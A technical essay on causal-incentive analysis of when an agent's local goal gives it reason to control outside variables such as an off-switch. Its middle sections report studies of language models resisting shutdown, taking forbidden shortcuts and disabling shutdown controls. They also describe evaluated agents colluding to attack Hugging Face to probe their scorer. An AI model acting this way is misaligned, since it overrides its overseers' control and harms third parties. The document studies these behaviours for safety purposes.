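Influence between a room and its surroundings often goes round in a loop. A cold room leads to complaints, the complaints lead the manager to restore the power, and the power warms the room. Giving each variable a separate node for each time step turns this loop into a path, because the temperature at time 0 and the temperature at time 3 are then different variables:

*R*₀ → *M*₁ → *P*₂ → *R*₃

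*Path-Specific Objectives* gives a general diagram that divides the state of the world into two parts and lets each variable depend only on the most recent time step. If we treat one part as the domain, an action at time *t* can change the outside part at *t* + 1, which can change the domain at *t* + 2.

The return delay, *r*, is the number of time steps an influence needs to leave the domain and affect it again. If there are several routes, *r* is the delay of the fastest one. Let *T* be the last time at which the state of the domain counts towards the utility. A decision at time *t* has an outside route only if

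*t* + *r* ≤ *T*.

Suppose the controller's message takes one step to reach the manager, the manager takes another to change the power, and the room takes a third to respond:

*D*ₜ → *M*ₜ₊₁ → *P*ₜ₊₂ → *R*ₜ₊₃

The return delay is 3. If *T* = 5, the decisions at times 0, 1 and 2 have outside routes, which return to the room at times 3, 4 and 5. A decision at time 3 could not affect the room from outside until time 6, when the temperature no longer counts. If *T* = 2, no decision has an outside route, because even an influence that leaves at time 0 does not return until time 3.

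Observations can shorten the delay. Suppose the manager also answers each message one step after the controller sends it, and the controller adjusts the heater as soon as it reads the answer. The room then responds at *t* + 2, so the return delay is 2. The decision at time 3 now also has a route when *T* = 5, as does the decision at time 0 when *T* = 2. A designer who timed only the power supply would wrongly conclude that a task with *T* = 2 is too short for any outside route.

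*T* depends on when the scoring stops, which may be later than when the agent stops working. If the controller runs only until time 2 but its designers measure the temperature at time 5, then *T* is 5.

### Shutdown tests on maths problems

In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave language models a bounded task, a set of maths problems in which asking for the next problem triggered a shutdown. The shutdown script was outside the maths, but it affected whether a model could answer the remaining problems. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

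Thorstad reports that when the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the resistance rate was 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3, and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt told the models to comply even if this interfered with their current task. It fell to 2% only when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were confused about what the user wanted. The user had asked them both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from doing so. DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of instructions. They counted a run as non-compliant unless the model immediately requested the next task, which was a stricter standard than Palisade's.

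Gemini complied with shutdown only 7% of the time when it had no advance warning. It often tried to submit its answers early or save its results instead. When the prompt warned that a shutdown message might come and told it to comply, compliance rose to 84%. When the prompt also said that this instruction took priority over all others, compliance reached 100%. It stayed there even when the team told Gemini that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clarified instructions.

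The team then restored the original instructions but moved the shutdown request to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. In a causal diagram, this change removes the path from the off-switch to the maths score. A model that cared only about the maths would have no reason to resist, but one that valued its own survival still would, so the result counts against a strong survival drive. It doesn't show whether the earlier resistance came from ambiguous instructions or from a goal confined to the maths that gave the model a reason to control the off-switch, because under either explanation, resistance should disappear once the maths is finished.

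The models also may not have taken the threat seriously. In 33% of the episodes where Gemini was given no warning and failed to comply, its reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With the warning, Gemini failed to comply in fewer episodes, but these doubts appeared in 89% of them. DeepMind did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but considered the environment too noisy to measure one.

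A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that clear instructions might override instrumental reasoning without removing it. A model could recognise that avoiding shutdown would help with its task but care more about obeying the user. Designers would then need to anticipate and forbid every harmful shortcut, which the commenter doubted would work for long. One of the investigators replied that the results required only "narrow" instrumental reasoning, in which a model avoids shutdown because being shut down would stop it from completing its current task. The investigator said the results gave no additional evidence that models seek to preserve themselves in general. The commenter answered that narrow reasoning was the concern, because it applies to so many tasks.

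An off-switch route also requires only narrow reasoning. The room controller has no general goal of surviving, but it still gains from keeping the caretaker away from the switch for as long as the room's temperature counts toward its objective.

### What happens when the outside action stops being useful

If models act outside the domain because doing so helps with the task, they should do it less when it no longer helps. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Instrumental Choices* with ten models and seven workplace tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions. In one task, a model had to keep a cloud service running on a tight budget and could take credits from another team without approval. In another, it had to preserve a training run that was about to end and could disable the shutdown controls. These shortcuts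 correspond to a supply route and an off-switch route, although the shutdown controls stop the training run rather than the model.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. When the official procedure could not finish the task, shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. In versions where the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the task reduced its use by 7.6 percentage points, from about 8% to less than 1%. Describing the task as critical made no difference.

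The rules permitted both useful and useless shortcuts, so comparing the two suggests that the models took shortcuts at least partly because of what the shortcuts would achieve. The effect of blocking the official procedure is harder to interpret because, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge, its size depends on how each task was built.

Not every model used an available route. In the budget task, when the official procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 may have had no incentive to take the credits, or it may have had one but given more weight to the rules. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their benchmark records models' behavior, not the goals behind it.

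### Requests to stop during software tasks

Many recent models rarely refuse to stop when they can check who is asking. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and tested seven models' responses 63,000 times in total. The models could verify whether each request came from a trusted operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (a set of software bugs to fix), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on conversations with real developers. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were at most 0.3% in all three settings.

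Much seems to depend on whether a model can tell that the request is genuine. In a smaller set of tests without verification, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench was 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. Doubt does not explain all the non-compliance, since about 61% of the non-compliant responses in the developer conversations came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. About a quarter of all non-compliant responses in those conversations put the task first. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi K3 verified the request but asked to postpone the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". One would expect this reasoning from an agent with an off-switch route, though a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

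These tests begin only after the shutdown request arrives, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that had manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant. The room controller's reassuring message to the caretaker is an action of this kind. A low refusal rate therefore does not show that a model would not interfere with the switch. The tests also cover only goals given to the models in their instructions, not goals they might have acquired in training.

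### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

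Each agent had the narrow task of exploiting one particular weakness in one program. But the benchmark's creators estimate that for 30% to 40% of the programs, the intended weakness cannot produce a solution. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. However, they believed the automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating.

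They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, according to Wijk and colleagues. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter account with the same title, reports that this was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning. Some agents were also looking for solutions to particular tasks. The main route therefore ran through both an observation and the scoring device:

attack → information about the scorer → later actions → score

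The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would read their records. They could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. A correct diagram of the evaluation would not have shown any need for the attack, because the route the agents acted on existed only in their beliefs about the scoring.

The incident shows that agents with narrow tasks can seriously harm a third party unconnected to those tasks. The agents' goals are much less clear. We would not expect an agent that cared only about its own score to risk it for the others, yet many did so to gather information for the group. Some may have thought they had nothing to lose. Agents recruiting volunteers often approached those with little budget left, and one recruiter argued that the agent it was addressing had already spoiled its chance of a valid score. But Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination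 to help other agents, and an OpenAI researcher told them that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some circumstances.

The evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

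One could learn more by telling the agents how the scorer really worked and rerunning the evaluation in a secure copy of the environment. If the agents no longer tried to attack anyone, this would suggest that they had done so to raise their scores. The test would not show whether they wanted high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else, such as approval from their developers, so it could not establish that their goals were local. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test because they could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents.

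## The exact condition on the domain

A power supply, an off switch and a thermometer's calibration have little in common except their position in the diagram. The agent's decision affects each of them, and each of them affects the utility. A domain is closed, meaning that it has no outside route, when no outside variable has both properties. Writing Desc(*D*) for the descendants of the decision and Anc(*U*) for the ancestors of the utility, the condition is

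Desc(*D*) ∩ Anc(*U*) ⊆ *I*.

A single-decision diagram with a local goal has no instrumental control incentive on any variable outside its domain if and only if the domain is closed, meaning that it contains every variable through which the decision can affect the utility.

The proof uses only Theorem 18, in which Everitt and colleagues showed that a diagram admits an incentive on *X* exactly when a directed path runs from the decision *D* through *X* to the utility *U*. If such a path exists, *X* is a descendant of *D* and an ancestor of *U*. Conversely, if *X* is both, we can join a path from *D* to *X* to a path from *X* to *U*. The two paths share no variable except *X*, because any other shared variable would be both an ancestor and a descendant of *X*, and the graph has no cycles. So the diagram admits an incentive on *X* exactly when *X* is both a descendant of *D* and an ancestor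 of *U*. Applying this to every variable outside the domain gives the result.

Checking the condition takes two passes over the diagram. The forward pass starts from the decision, follows the arrows and marks everything it reaches. The backward pass starts from the utility and does the same with the arrows reversed. In the room example, both passes reach the heater, the temperature, the manager and the power supply. The manager and the power supply lie outside the domain and have two marks, so the domain is not closed. Without the arrow from the decision to the manager, the forward pass would reach only the heater and the temperature, and if the arrow from the power supply to the heater were missing instead, the backward pass would not reach the power supply or the manager.

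Closure is a relation between a domain, a decision and a utility, so the same room may be closed for a controller that has only a dial and open for one that also has an email account. If an agent acts repeatedly, closure has to be checked separately for each decision. A late decision may pass the check even if an early one fails, once less time remains than the return delay.

The proof doesn't require the goal to be local. If the designers added a point to the score on sunny days, the goal would no longer be local, because the utility would depend directly on the weather, which is outside the domain. The controller would still have no incentive to control the weather, because it can't affect the weather. Locality does make violations easier to find, because every outside route then has to come back into the domain, so designers who check every arrow entering it will find them all.

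### Three stronger conditions

Several simpler conditions also remove the incentive, and designers could easily take one of them for the exact one.

*Containment* holds when the decision affects nothing outside the domain, and *shielding* holds when nothing outside the domain affects the utility. Either condition is sufficient to rule out a route from the decision to the utility through an outside variable, because such a variable would violate both.

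The remaining condition is that the domain's variables and the agent's decision together form a convex set, a term from graph theory. In *Convex sets in acyclic digraphs*, Balister, Gerke and Gutin (2007) call a set of nodes convex if no directed path between two of its members passes through a node outside the set. In the room, the heater and the temperature form a convex set on their own, because the only path between them is a single arrow. The controller can still reach them through the manager, since that route starts at the decision, which is not one of the domain's variables. When the decision is included, the path from it through the manager and the power supply to the heater joins two members and passes outside the set, so the set is not convex.

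With that correction, convexity is sufficient when the goal is local. Suppose a route from the decision to the utility passed outside the domain. Because the goal is local, the last variable before the utility would be inside the domain, so the route would leave the domain and return to it, which convexity rules out. The argument fails without locality. The decision, the heater and the temperature could form a convex set, but if the utility depended on the electricity bill, the bill could lie outside that set on a route to the utility.

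None of the three conditions is necessary. Suppose the heater's exhaust warms the street (*S*) and the weather (*W*) cools the room:

*D* → *H* → *R* → *U*

*H* → *S*

*W* → *R*

The domain again contains *H* and *R*. The decision affects the street, which is outside the domain, so containment fails. The weather is also outside and affects the utility, so shielding fails too. But the street has no effect on the room, and the controller has no effect on the weather. Neither variable is on a route, so the domain is closed.

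An extended version of the online lecture example from Carey and colleagues has the same structure. Student illness and the number of graduate students in the class both affect attendance, but neither is downstream of the decision, so the lecturer has no incentive to control them. If the domain contains only attendance and test results, shielding fails but the domain is still closed.

Shielding also fails whenever an agent uses outside information. If the controller reads a weather forecast before setting the heater, the forecast affects the room's temperature through that decision, so it is an ancestor of the utility. This failure is harmless, because whatever the agent observes before deciding cannot be an effect of the decision. Designers who required shielding would have to keep the controller from learning anything useful about the outside.

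Convexity fails in a different case. Suppose a computer in the basement measures the daylight (*L*) falling into the room and opens a roof vent (*V*) when it is bright, which cools the room:

*D* → *H* → *R* → *U*

*L* → *V* → *R*

If the domain contains the daylight, the heater and the temperature, the path from *L* to *R* leaves the domain and comes back. The controller can't change the daylight, so it can't reach this path, and the domain is closed. Adding the street and the weather to the same diagram would give a closed domain that meets none of the three conditions.

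The stronger conditions are still useful because each requires less knowledge. Designers can check containment without knowing what the agent values, so the result still holds if its goal changes. Checking shielding doesn't require knowing what the agent can do, so that result holds even if the agent acquires new abilities. For example, a controller in a shielded room would gain nothing by learning to write to the manager. The exact condition is more fragile, because adding a single arrow between two outside variables, or from one of them to the room, can break it. For example, if the exhaust rose past the window and warmed the room, the street would be on a route.

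### Causal closure in philosophy

Philosophers use their own notion of a causally closed domain, mainly in arguments about the mind. *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* (Papineau, 2005) says roughly that if a physical effect has a sufficient immediate cause, it has a sufficient immediate physical cause. "Sufficient" means that the physical cause does not need help from a nonphysical one, and "immediate" rules out a physical cause that works through a nonphysical intermediary. Physicalists combine this with the observation that thoughts cause bodily movements. If every bodily movement already has a sufficient physical cause, then either thoughts are physical or each movement has two separate causes, like the death of a man who is shot and struck by lightning at the same moment. The second option seems absurd as a general rule.

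Closure in this sense, which is the usual one, restricts the influences that enter a domain but not those that leave it. Montero, in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, gives the example of a punch in the gut that puts a nonphysical soul into a state of pain. The punch would be a physical cause with a nonphysical effect, but the physical world could still be closed. She also discusses Jaegwon Kim's two-way version, on which no causal chain crosses the boundary in either direction, but considers it stronger than the argument about the mind requires.

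How close depends on the wording. Lowe (2000), in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, compares eight formulations and finds that they are not equivalent. One is that no physical effect has a nonphysical cause. A weaker one is that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Lowe objects that the weaker principle allows a physical event to cause a nonphysical mental event, which then causes a bodily movement. The principle still holds in this case because the original physical event is a sufficient cause of the movement, even though it acts through the mental event.

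If we replace "physical" with "inside", Lowe's chain is an outside route. Suppose the manager always does what the controller asks. The controller's message is then enough to keep the heater running, so someone who looked only for a sufficient cause on the controller's side would call the domain closed. But the manager would still be on the path, and an agent's incentives depend on the intermediate steps.

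Lowe also formulates a principle that covers those steps. It requires the immediate causes of a physical event, the immediate causes of those causes, and so on, all to be physical. In a causal diagram, these are the event's ancestors. If we apply the principle to a domain and leave out the decision, it rules out any arrow from an outside variable to an inside one. This is enough to close the domain for a local goal, but it is far stronger than the agent's case requires, because it also excludes outside causes that the agent cannot influence.

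One of Papineau's examples shows the difference. Biology is not causally closed, because a meteorite, a non-biological object, helped to wipe out the dinosaurs. But no dinosaur could do anything about the meteorite, so no dinosaur's decision could have affected the biological domain through it. As far as the meteorite is concerned, that domain was closed in the sense that matters for incentives.

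Lowe believes that even the requirement on all ancestors leaves a gap, because a mental event might make it the case that certain brain events cause a movement without itself being a cause in the chain. Whether this makes sense for minds is disputed, but a causal diagram has no such gap. If the manager can rewire the heater so that it no longer warms the room, the manager's action helps determine the room's temperature, so a correct diagram has an arrow from the action to the temperature.

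### Closing a domain by enlarging it

Any domain can become closed if its designers are willing to move the boundary. They only have to add every outside variable that lies on an outside route:

*I*\* = *I* ∪ (Desc(*D*) ∩ Anc(*U*)).

*I*\* is the smallest closed domain that contains *I*, and a goal that is local to *I* is also local to *I*\*. It is closed because it contains every variable on a path from the decision to the utility. It is the smallest because every closed domain must contain those variables, so any closed domain that contains *I* must contain all of *I*\*. One round of additions is enough because whether a variable lies on such a path doesn't depend on the domain's boundary.

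For the room, the enlarged domain contains the heater, the temperature, the power supply and the manager. It meets the exact condition, but influence over the power is still worth 0.19 to the controller, which still writes to the manager. The definition of the instrumental control incentive refers to the decision, the variable and the utility but not the domain, so moving the boundary can't change any incentive. It changes only which incentives count as incentives to control something outside the domain. In the extreme case, a domain that includes every variable in the diagram is closed for every agent, since there is nothing outside it.

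Montero finds one version of the philosophers' thesis similarly empty. If "physical" means whatever physics can account for, then any fundamental mental forces that researchers discovered would count as physical, because physicists would study them and a complete physics would include them. The physical world would remain closed only because of that definition, and someone who believes that mind is a basic feature of the world could accept the thesis without changing their view. Montero instead defines the physical as whatever is not mental at its most fundamental level. This puts the boundary where the dispute is, so whether anything crosses it becomes a real question.

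The same remedy works for agents. Designers learn something from closure only if they chose the boundary for reasons other than the paths in the diagram, because drawing it from the paths guarantees closure. They might include the variables they are content to let the controller steer, such as the heater and the temperature of the room, and exclude those they are not, such as the manager's decisions and the neighbours' electricity. If that domain turns out to be closed, they have learned that the controller has no reason to steer the variables they excluded.

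Enlarging the domain is more useful for identifying unwanted incentives than for fixing the problem. The variables in *I*\* but not in *I* are exactly those on which the diagram admits an unwanted incentive. For each one, the designers can either accept the controller's influence or look for a way to break the route. In a building with shared circuits, complaining tenants and a caretaker, there could be many such variables.

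### Leaving variables out and merging them

The condition applies to a diagram, and someone has to choose the diagram's variables. Leaving the manager and the power supply out of the room example gives

*D* → *H* → *R* → *U*.

Everything in this diagram is correct. The decision does affect the heater's output, partly through the switch and partly through the manager, and the probability of a warm room is still 0.80 without a message and 0.99 with one. But the diagram has no outside variables left, so the domain is closed and also meets all three of the stronger conditions, even though the controller still writes to the manager. The graphical criterion identifies every incentive on the variables in a correct diagram, but it can't be applied to variables that the diagram leaves out.

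The problem is that whether an influence counts as direct depends on the chosen variables. An arrow from the decision to the heater means only that no other variable in the diagram lies between them. Philosophers face the same difficulty with the word "immediate". Lowe remarks in passing that what counts as an immediate cause depends on how finely one divides up events.

A route disappears only if the modeller leaves out every outside variable on it. If the diagram omitted the manager but kept the power supply, an arrow would run from the decision to the power supply, and the check would still find the route. One outside node on each route, even a crude one, is therefore enough for the check to detect it. The difficult part is thinking of the routes, and the best way to find them is to question the arrows that seem most obvious, for example by asking whether the controller affects the heater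 only through the switch.

Merging variables causes the opposite error. Researchers who group variables into clusters usually draw an arrow from one cluster to another whenever any member of the one has an arrow to any member of the other, which is the rule in *From Local to Cluster* (2026). Suppose a modeller merges the street and the weather into a single node for outdoor conditions, *O*. The heater still affects the room directly. But because the heater affects the street and the weather affects the room, the diagram now also has a path through *O*:

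*D* → *H* → *R* → *U*

*H* → *O* → *R*

The path through *O* is a false outside route, as a calculation with the separate variables shows. Suppose the running heater keeps the room warm on nine nights out of ten, and on the tenth the weather is too cold for it. If the heater still ran but outdoor conditions took the values they would have had with it off, the street would be colder and the weather would be the same, so the room would still be warm on nine nights out of ten. The controller therefore gains nothing from its influence on outdoor conditions.

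Merging can also produce a cycle. If heat leaks from the room to the street, there is an arrow from the room to outdoor conditions and another back, although the room doesn't affect the weather. *Note on the identification of total effect in Cluster-DAGs with cycles* (2025) studies diagrams in which the clusters form cycles but the underlying variables do not. Theorem 18 assumes a graph without cycles, so the modeller would have to separate the variables again before applying it. In their example of a system that recommends posts, Everitt and colleagues avoid such a cycle by distinguishing the user's opinions before reading the posts from those afterwards. The system can influence only the later opinions. A single node for the user's opinions would both affect the choice of posts and depend on it.

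The two errors are not equally bad. Merging outside variables with one another can raise a false alarm but cannot hide a real route, because every arrow on the route survives as an arrow between clusters or lies within one. Leaving variables out can hide a real route. A modeller who is unsure how much detail to include would do better to lump outside things together than to drop them. (Lumping an outside variable together with an inside one is another matter, since it moves the boundary. A single node for "heating" that included the power supply would put the supply inside the domain.)

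Following this advice to its limit gives a diagram with one node for everything outside the domain. That node is on a route if the decision affects anything outside and anything outside affects the utility, so the exact condition then holds only if containment or shielding does. A designer can treat the street and the weather as harmless only by knowing enough to tell them apart. Cautious designers who know little about the surroundings therefore have good reason to aim for one of the stronger conditions.

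A modeller can choose the right variables and still miss an arrow. Everitt and colleagues compare a correct diagram with one that lacks the arrow from a variable to the utility, and show that both can predict the same results for every policy the agent might follow. Suppose the manager always does what the controller's message asks, and the designers have included the power supply in the domain. In the true diagram, the message affects the manager, who affects the power. In a false one, the message affects the power directly and the manager's action affects nothing. Only the true diagram has an outside route, but both predict the same messages and temperatures whatever policy the controller tries. To distinguish them, someone would have to change what the manager does without changing the message, for example by asking the manager to cut the power on a night when the controller had asked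 for it to stay on.

Everitt and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the causal relationships often follow from design choices. The controller's designers know what its utility depends on because they built it that way, but they did not build the manager.

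## Which kinds of screening off are enough

Designers often don't know enough to tell which outside variables are harmless. They might instead look for a layer of variables between the domain and everything else, so that they only need to check the layer. Probability theory makes this idea precise with the notion of screening off. One variable screens off a second from a third if, once we know the first, learning the second gives us no further information about the third.

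The chain *P* → *H* → *R*, from the power supply through the heater to the room's temperature, is a simple case. Someone who already knows the heater's output learns nothing more about the temperature by hearing that the power is on:

Pr(*r* | *h*, *p*) = Pr(*r* | *h*).

The graphical test for this is d-separation, which Everitt and colleagues also use in their proofs. It considers paths that follow arrows in either direction. Knowing the middle variable blocks a path if that variable passes influence along, as in the chain above, or is a common cause of its two neighbours. If the middle variable is instead a common effect of its neighbours, the path is blocked until we learn that variable or one of its descendants. For example, the heater is a common effect of its switch and the power supply. If the controller sends no messages, we can't infer anything about the supply from the switch alone,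 but if the switch is on and the heater is cold, we can infer a power cut. A set of variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them. The two are then independent, given the set, in every model with that graph.

### Why a barrier to information does not stop control

In every diagram with a local goal, the inside causes and the decision together screen off the utility from everything outside. The utility has no effects, so once we know its direct causes, we can learn nothing more about it from any other variable. This holds even when the controller writes to the manager, so this screening off cannot be what removes an incentive.

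Suppose again that the heater is permanently on, so the controller decides only whether to write. We can then shorten the diagram to

*D* → *P* → *R* → *U*,

with the temperature as the only inside variable. A visitor who finds the room warm knows that the utility is 1, and a report on the power supply would add nothing. The expected utility of a decision *d* is

E[*U* | do(*d*)] = Σ Pr(*p* | *d*) · Pr(*r* | *p*) · E[*U* | *r*],

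summed over the possible values of *p* and *r*. Because of the screening off, *p* does not appear in the last factor. It still appears in the first two, and the controller's influence runs through those. The expected utility is 0.80 without a message and 0.99 with one, as before, so the incentive on the power is still 0.19.

The visitor takes the temperature as given, but the controller's decision changes it. The temperature screens off the power from the utility because the power affects the utility only through the temperature.

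A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens a region off from the rest of the graph. For a single variable, it consists of the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents. An agent whose goal lies within the blanket can still have reason to control what lies beyond it, even though nothing beyond the blanket adds information about the region once the blanket's values are known. In the chain, the utility's blanket is the room's temperature and the power supply lies beyond it, but the controller still gains 0.19 by influencing the power.

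A comment on *Locality of goals* draws a more careful conclusion. If a blanket surrounds some variable *X*, anything outside the blanket depends on *X* only through some summary *f*(*X*). An agent whose goal concerns only things outside the blanket will care about controlling *f*(*X*) but not the rest of *X*. The commenter thought this sounded like instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means. In the room example, *X* could be the state of the building's whole electrical system and *f*(*X*) whether the room's socket is live. The controller has no reason to influence which of two transformers feeds the socket, but it has a reason to influence anything that could cut the socket off. A blanket reduces the number of facts beyond the agent's domain that matter to the agent, possibly to one, but that fact can still matter a great deal.

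Research on planning uses screening off for a different purpose, to let one agent in a large system plan with a small model. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) defines a "d-separating set", the local information an agent needs to predict how the rest of the system will influence its own part. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, give the example of a planetary rover that moves more reliably when a satellite sends it a route plan. The satellite's choices depend on its battery and possibly much else, but the rover can leave all of that out of its model. To predict whether the next plan will come, it only needs to remember when earlier plans were available.

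Now suppose the rover could also radio the satellite to ask for a plan. A record of its requests would help to predict the satellite's behaviour, so it would have to join the d-separating set. Plans made in the small model are as good as plans made in the full one, so the rover would still ask whenever asking helped. Exact screening off of this kind therefore preserves the agent's incentives.

### Holding a variable fixed

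Making a variable on an outside route independent of the decision breaks that route. This can be done by holding the variable fixed, which means setting it by a mechanism that the decision cannot affect. Doing so is an intervention, so it removes the arrows into the variable from its old causes. The value need not be constant, and a timer or a coin toss could set it. If every outside route passes through at least one fixed variable, all of the routes are broken and the domain meets the condition for closure.

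Suppose one outside route to the room's temperature runs through the manager and the power supply, and another through the tenant and the window. The designers could connect the heater to a battery that nobody can switch off, and lock the window. The controller could still persuade the manager to leave the power on and the tenant to leave the window shut, but this wouldn't make the room any warmer. The designers don't need to fix what people do, as long as they fix a later step in each route.

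Observing a variable is no substitute. Suppose the designers leave the supply as it was and install a meter that records whether the power is on. The room is warm on every night with power and cold on every night without it, so an auditor who compares only nights with the same meter reading will find that messages make no difference:

Pr(warm | *D* = 1, *P* = on) = Pr(warm | *D* = 0, *P* = on) = 1.

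With the battery, the auditor would find the same two probabilities. But with the meter, the controller can raise the number of nights the power is on from 80 in a hundred to 99, so the message is worth 0.19. It is worth nothing with the battery.

Fixing a variable limits what the agent can achieve if useful inside paths also run through it. Every path in the room example passes through the heater's output, so fixing that output with a timer would cut the route through the manager but also disconnect the controller's own dial. Suppose half the nights are cold and need a high setting, and half are mild and need a low one. With a guaranteed power supply, a controller that reads the forecast can choose the right setting every night and score 1. If a timer holds the heater at either setting, the room is comfortable on only half the nights, and the expected utility is 0.5 whatever the controller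 does.

In principle, designers can always avoid this drawback. Every outside route contains an outside variable and no inside path does, so they can cut all the outside routes by fixing outside variables alone. But they may not control enough of those variables. They can install a battery, but they can't fix what every neighbour, tenant and electricity company does, and the nearest variable they do control may be the heater.

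Fixing an outside variable can also defeat its purpose. If a timer operated the off switch, the controller would have no reason to send the caretaker reassuring messages, but the caretaker would also be unable to switch the controller off after seeing it do something alarming. For people to correct an agent in response to its behaviour, its behaviour has to be able to affect the switch. (Designers can instead fix a variable only within the agent's objective and leave the real one free, which is a different remedy.)

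### The transition condition

Another approach is to leave the outside free but require that nothing the agent can change there affects the domain. Let *i* be the present state of the domain and *a* the agent's action. Divide the outside into *w*, the factors the agent cannot affect, such as the weather, and *s*, everything else, such as the street that the heater's exhaust warms. With primes for the next time step, the transition condition is

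Pr(*i*′, *w*′ | *i*, *w*, *s*, *a*) = Pr(*w*′ | *w*) · Pr(*i*′ | *i*, *w*, *a*).

Only the left side includes *s*. The weather develops on its own, and the room's next state depends only on its present state, the weather and the controller's action. The condition does not limit how much the controller can change the street.

Both parts of this condition have precedents in reinforcement learning research on speeding up training. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call part of the state "exogenous" if it develops independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state. In their example, an agent adjusts the settings of a mobile phone network, but customers' behaviour and the atmosphere also affect performance. Such factors make it hard to tell whether an action helped. If the reward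 is the sum of an exogenous part and a remainder, the agent can train on the remainder alone, because any policy that is optimal for the remainder is also optimal for the whole reward.

This division does not rule out outside routes, because it groups together everything the agent can affect. The manager and the power supply would be in the same group as the heater. It also takes little for a process to have an exogenous part, which is a part that the agent's actions do not affect. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* shows that any Markov decision process with discrete states and actions can be rewritten to have one. Markov decision processes are the standard model of an agent acting step by step, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

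*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) includes the part corresponding to *s*. In its example, someone opens a curtain to let in the sun, which scares away a nearby bird, while a plane crosses the sky far off. The person controls the curtain, which matters to the goal, and affects the bird, which is irrelevant to it. The weather matters but is beyond the person's control, and the plane is neither controllable nor relevant. In the general model, anything may affect the bird's part of the state, but that part affects only itself, so an agent can ignore it without loss.

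Wang and colleagues' condition is stricter than the transition condition in one respect, because their uncontrollable factors must not affect the controllable ones. This condition fits the curtain, which is best open in any weather. But the weather cools the room, so the controller has to take it into account. Wang and colleagues give the similar example of a sailor, who cannot control the wind but should not ignore it.

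We can now prove by induction that no influence returns. Suppose the agent bases each action on *i* and *w* only. The claim is that, given the present *i*, *w* and *a*, the probabilities of the domain's state and the weather *n* steps later do not depend on *s*. For *n* = 1, this follows directly from the transition condition. If it is true for *n*, then

Pr(*i*ₙ₊₁, *w*ₙ₊₁ | *i*₀, *w*₀, *s*₀, *a*₀) = Σ Pr(*i*ₙ, *w*ₙ | *i*₀, *w*₀, *a*₀) · π(*a*ₙ | *i*ₙ, *w*ₙ) · Pr(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*ₙ) · Pr(*i*ₙ₊₁ | *i*ₙ, *w*ₙ, *a*ₙ),

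where the sum runs over *i*ₙ, *w*ₙ and *a*ₙ. No factor on the right contains *s*, so the claim is also true for *n* + 1. If we start counting just after the controller has warmed the street, the result is that the warmer street never changes the probability of any later room temperature.

An agent that could also see *s* would not do better by using it. Let *V*ₙ be the highest expected utility with *n* steps left, and *u* the utility from a single step. *V*₀ is zero, and if *V*ₙ₋₁ does not depend on *s*, then neither does

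*V*ₙ(*i*, *w*) = max over *a* of { *u*(*i*, *a*) + Σ Pr(*w*′ | *w*) · Pr(*i*′ | *i*, *w*, *a*) · *V*ₙ₋₁(*i*′, *w*′) }.

Dietterich and colleagues prove their result with the same kind of induction on the number of steps left. It follows that at least one optimal policy ignores *s*. That is enough to rule out an instrumental control incentive, which exists only if every optimal policy gives rise to it.

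The proof relies on two easily overlooked assumptions, one of which is that the agent can observe *w*. In the earlier example of the manager's notice, the transition condition holds with the power cut as *w* and the notice as *s*, but getting the manager to post the notice was still worth 0.2 because the controller had no other way to learn of the cut.

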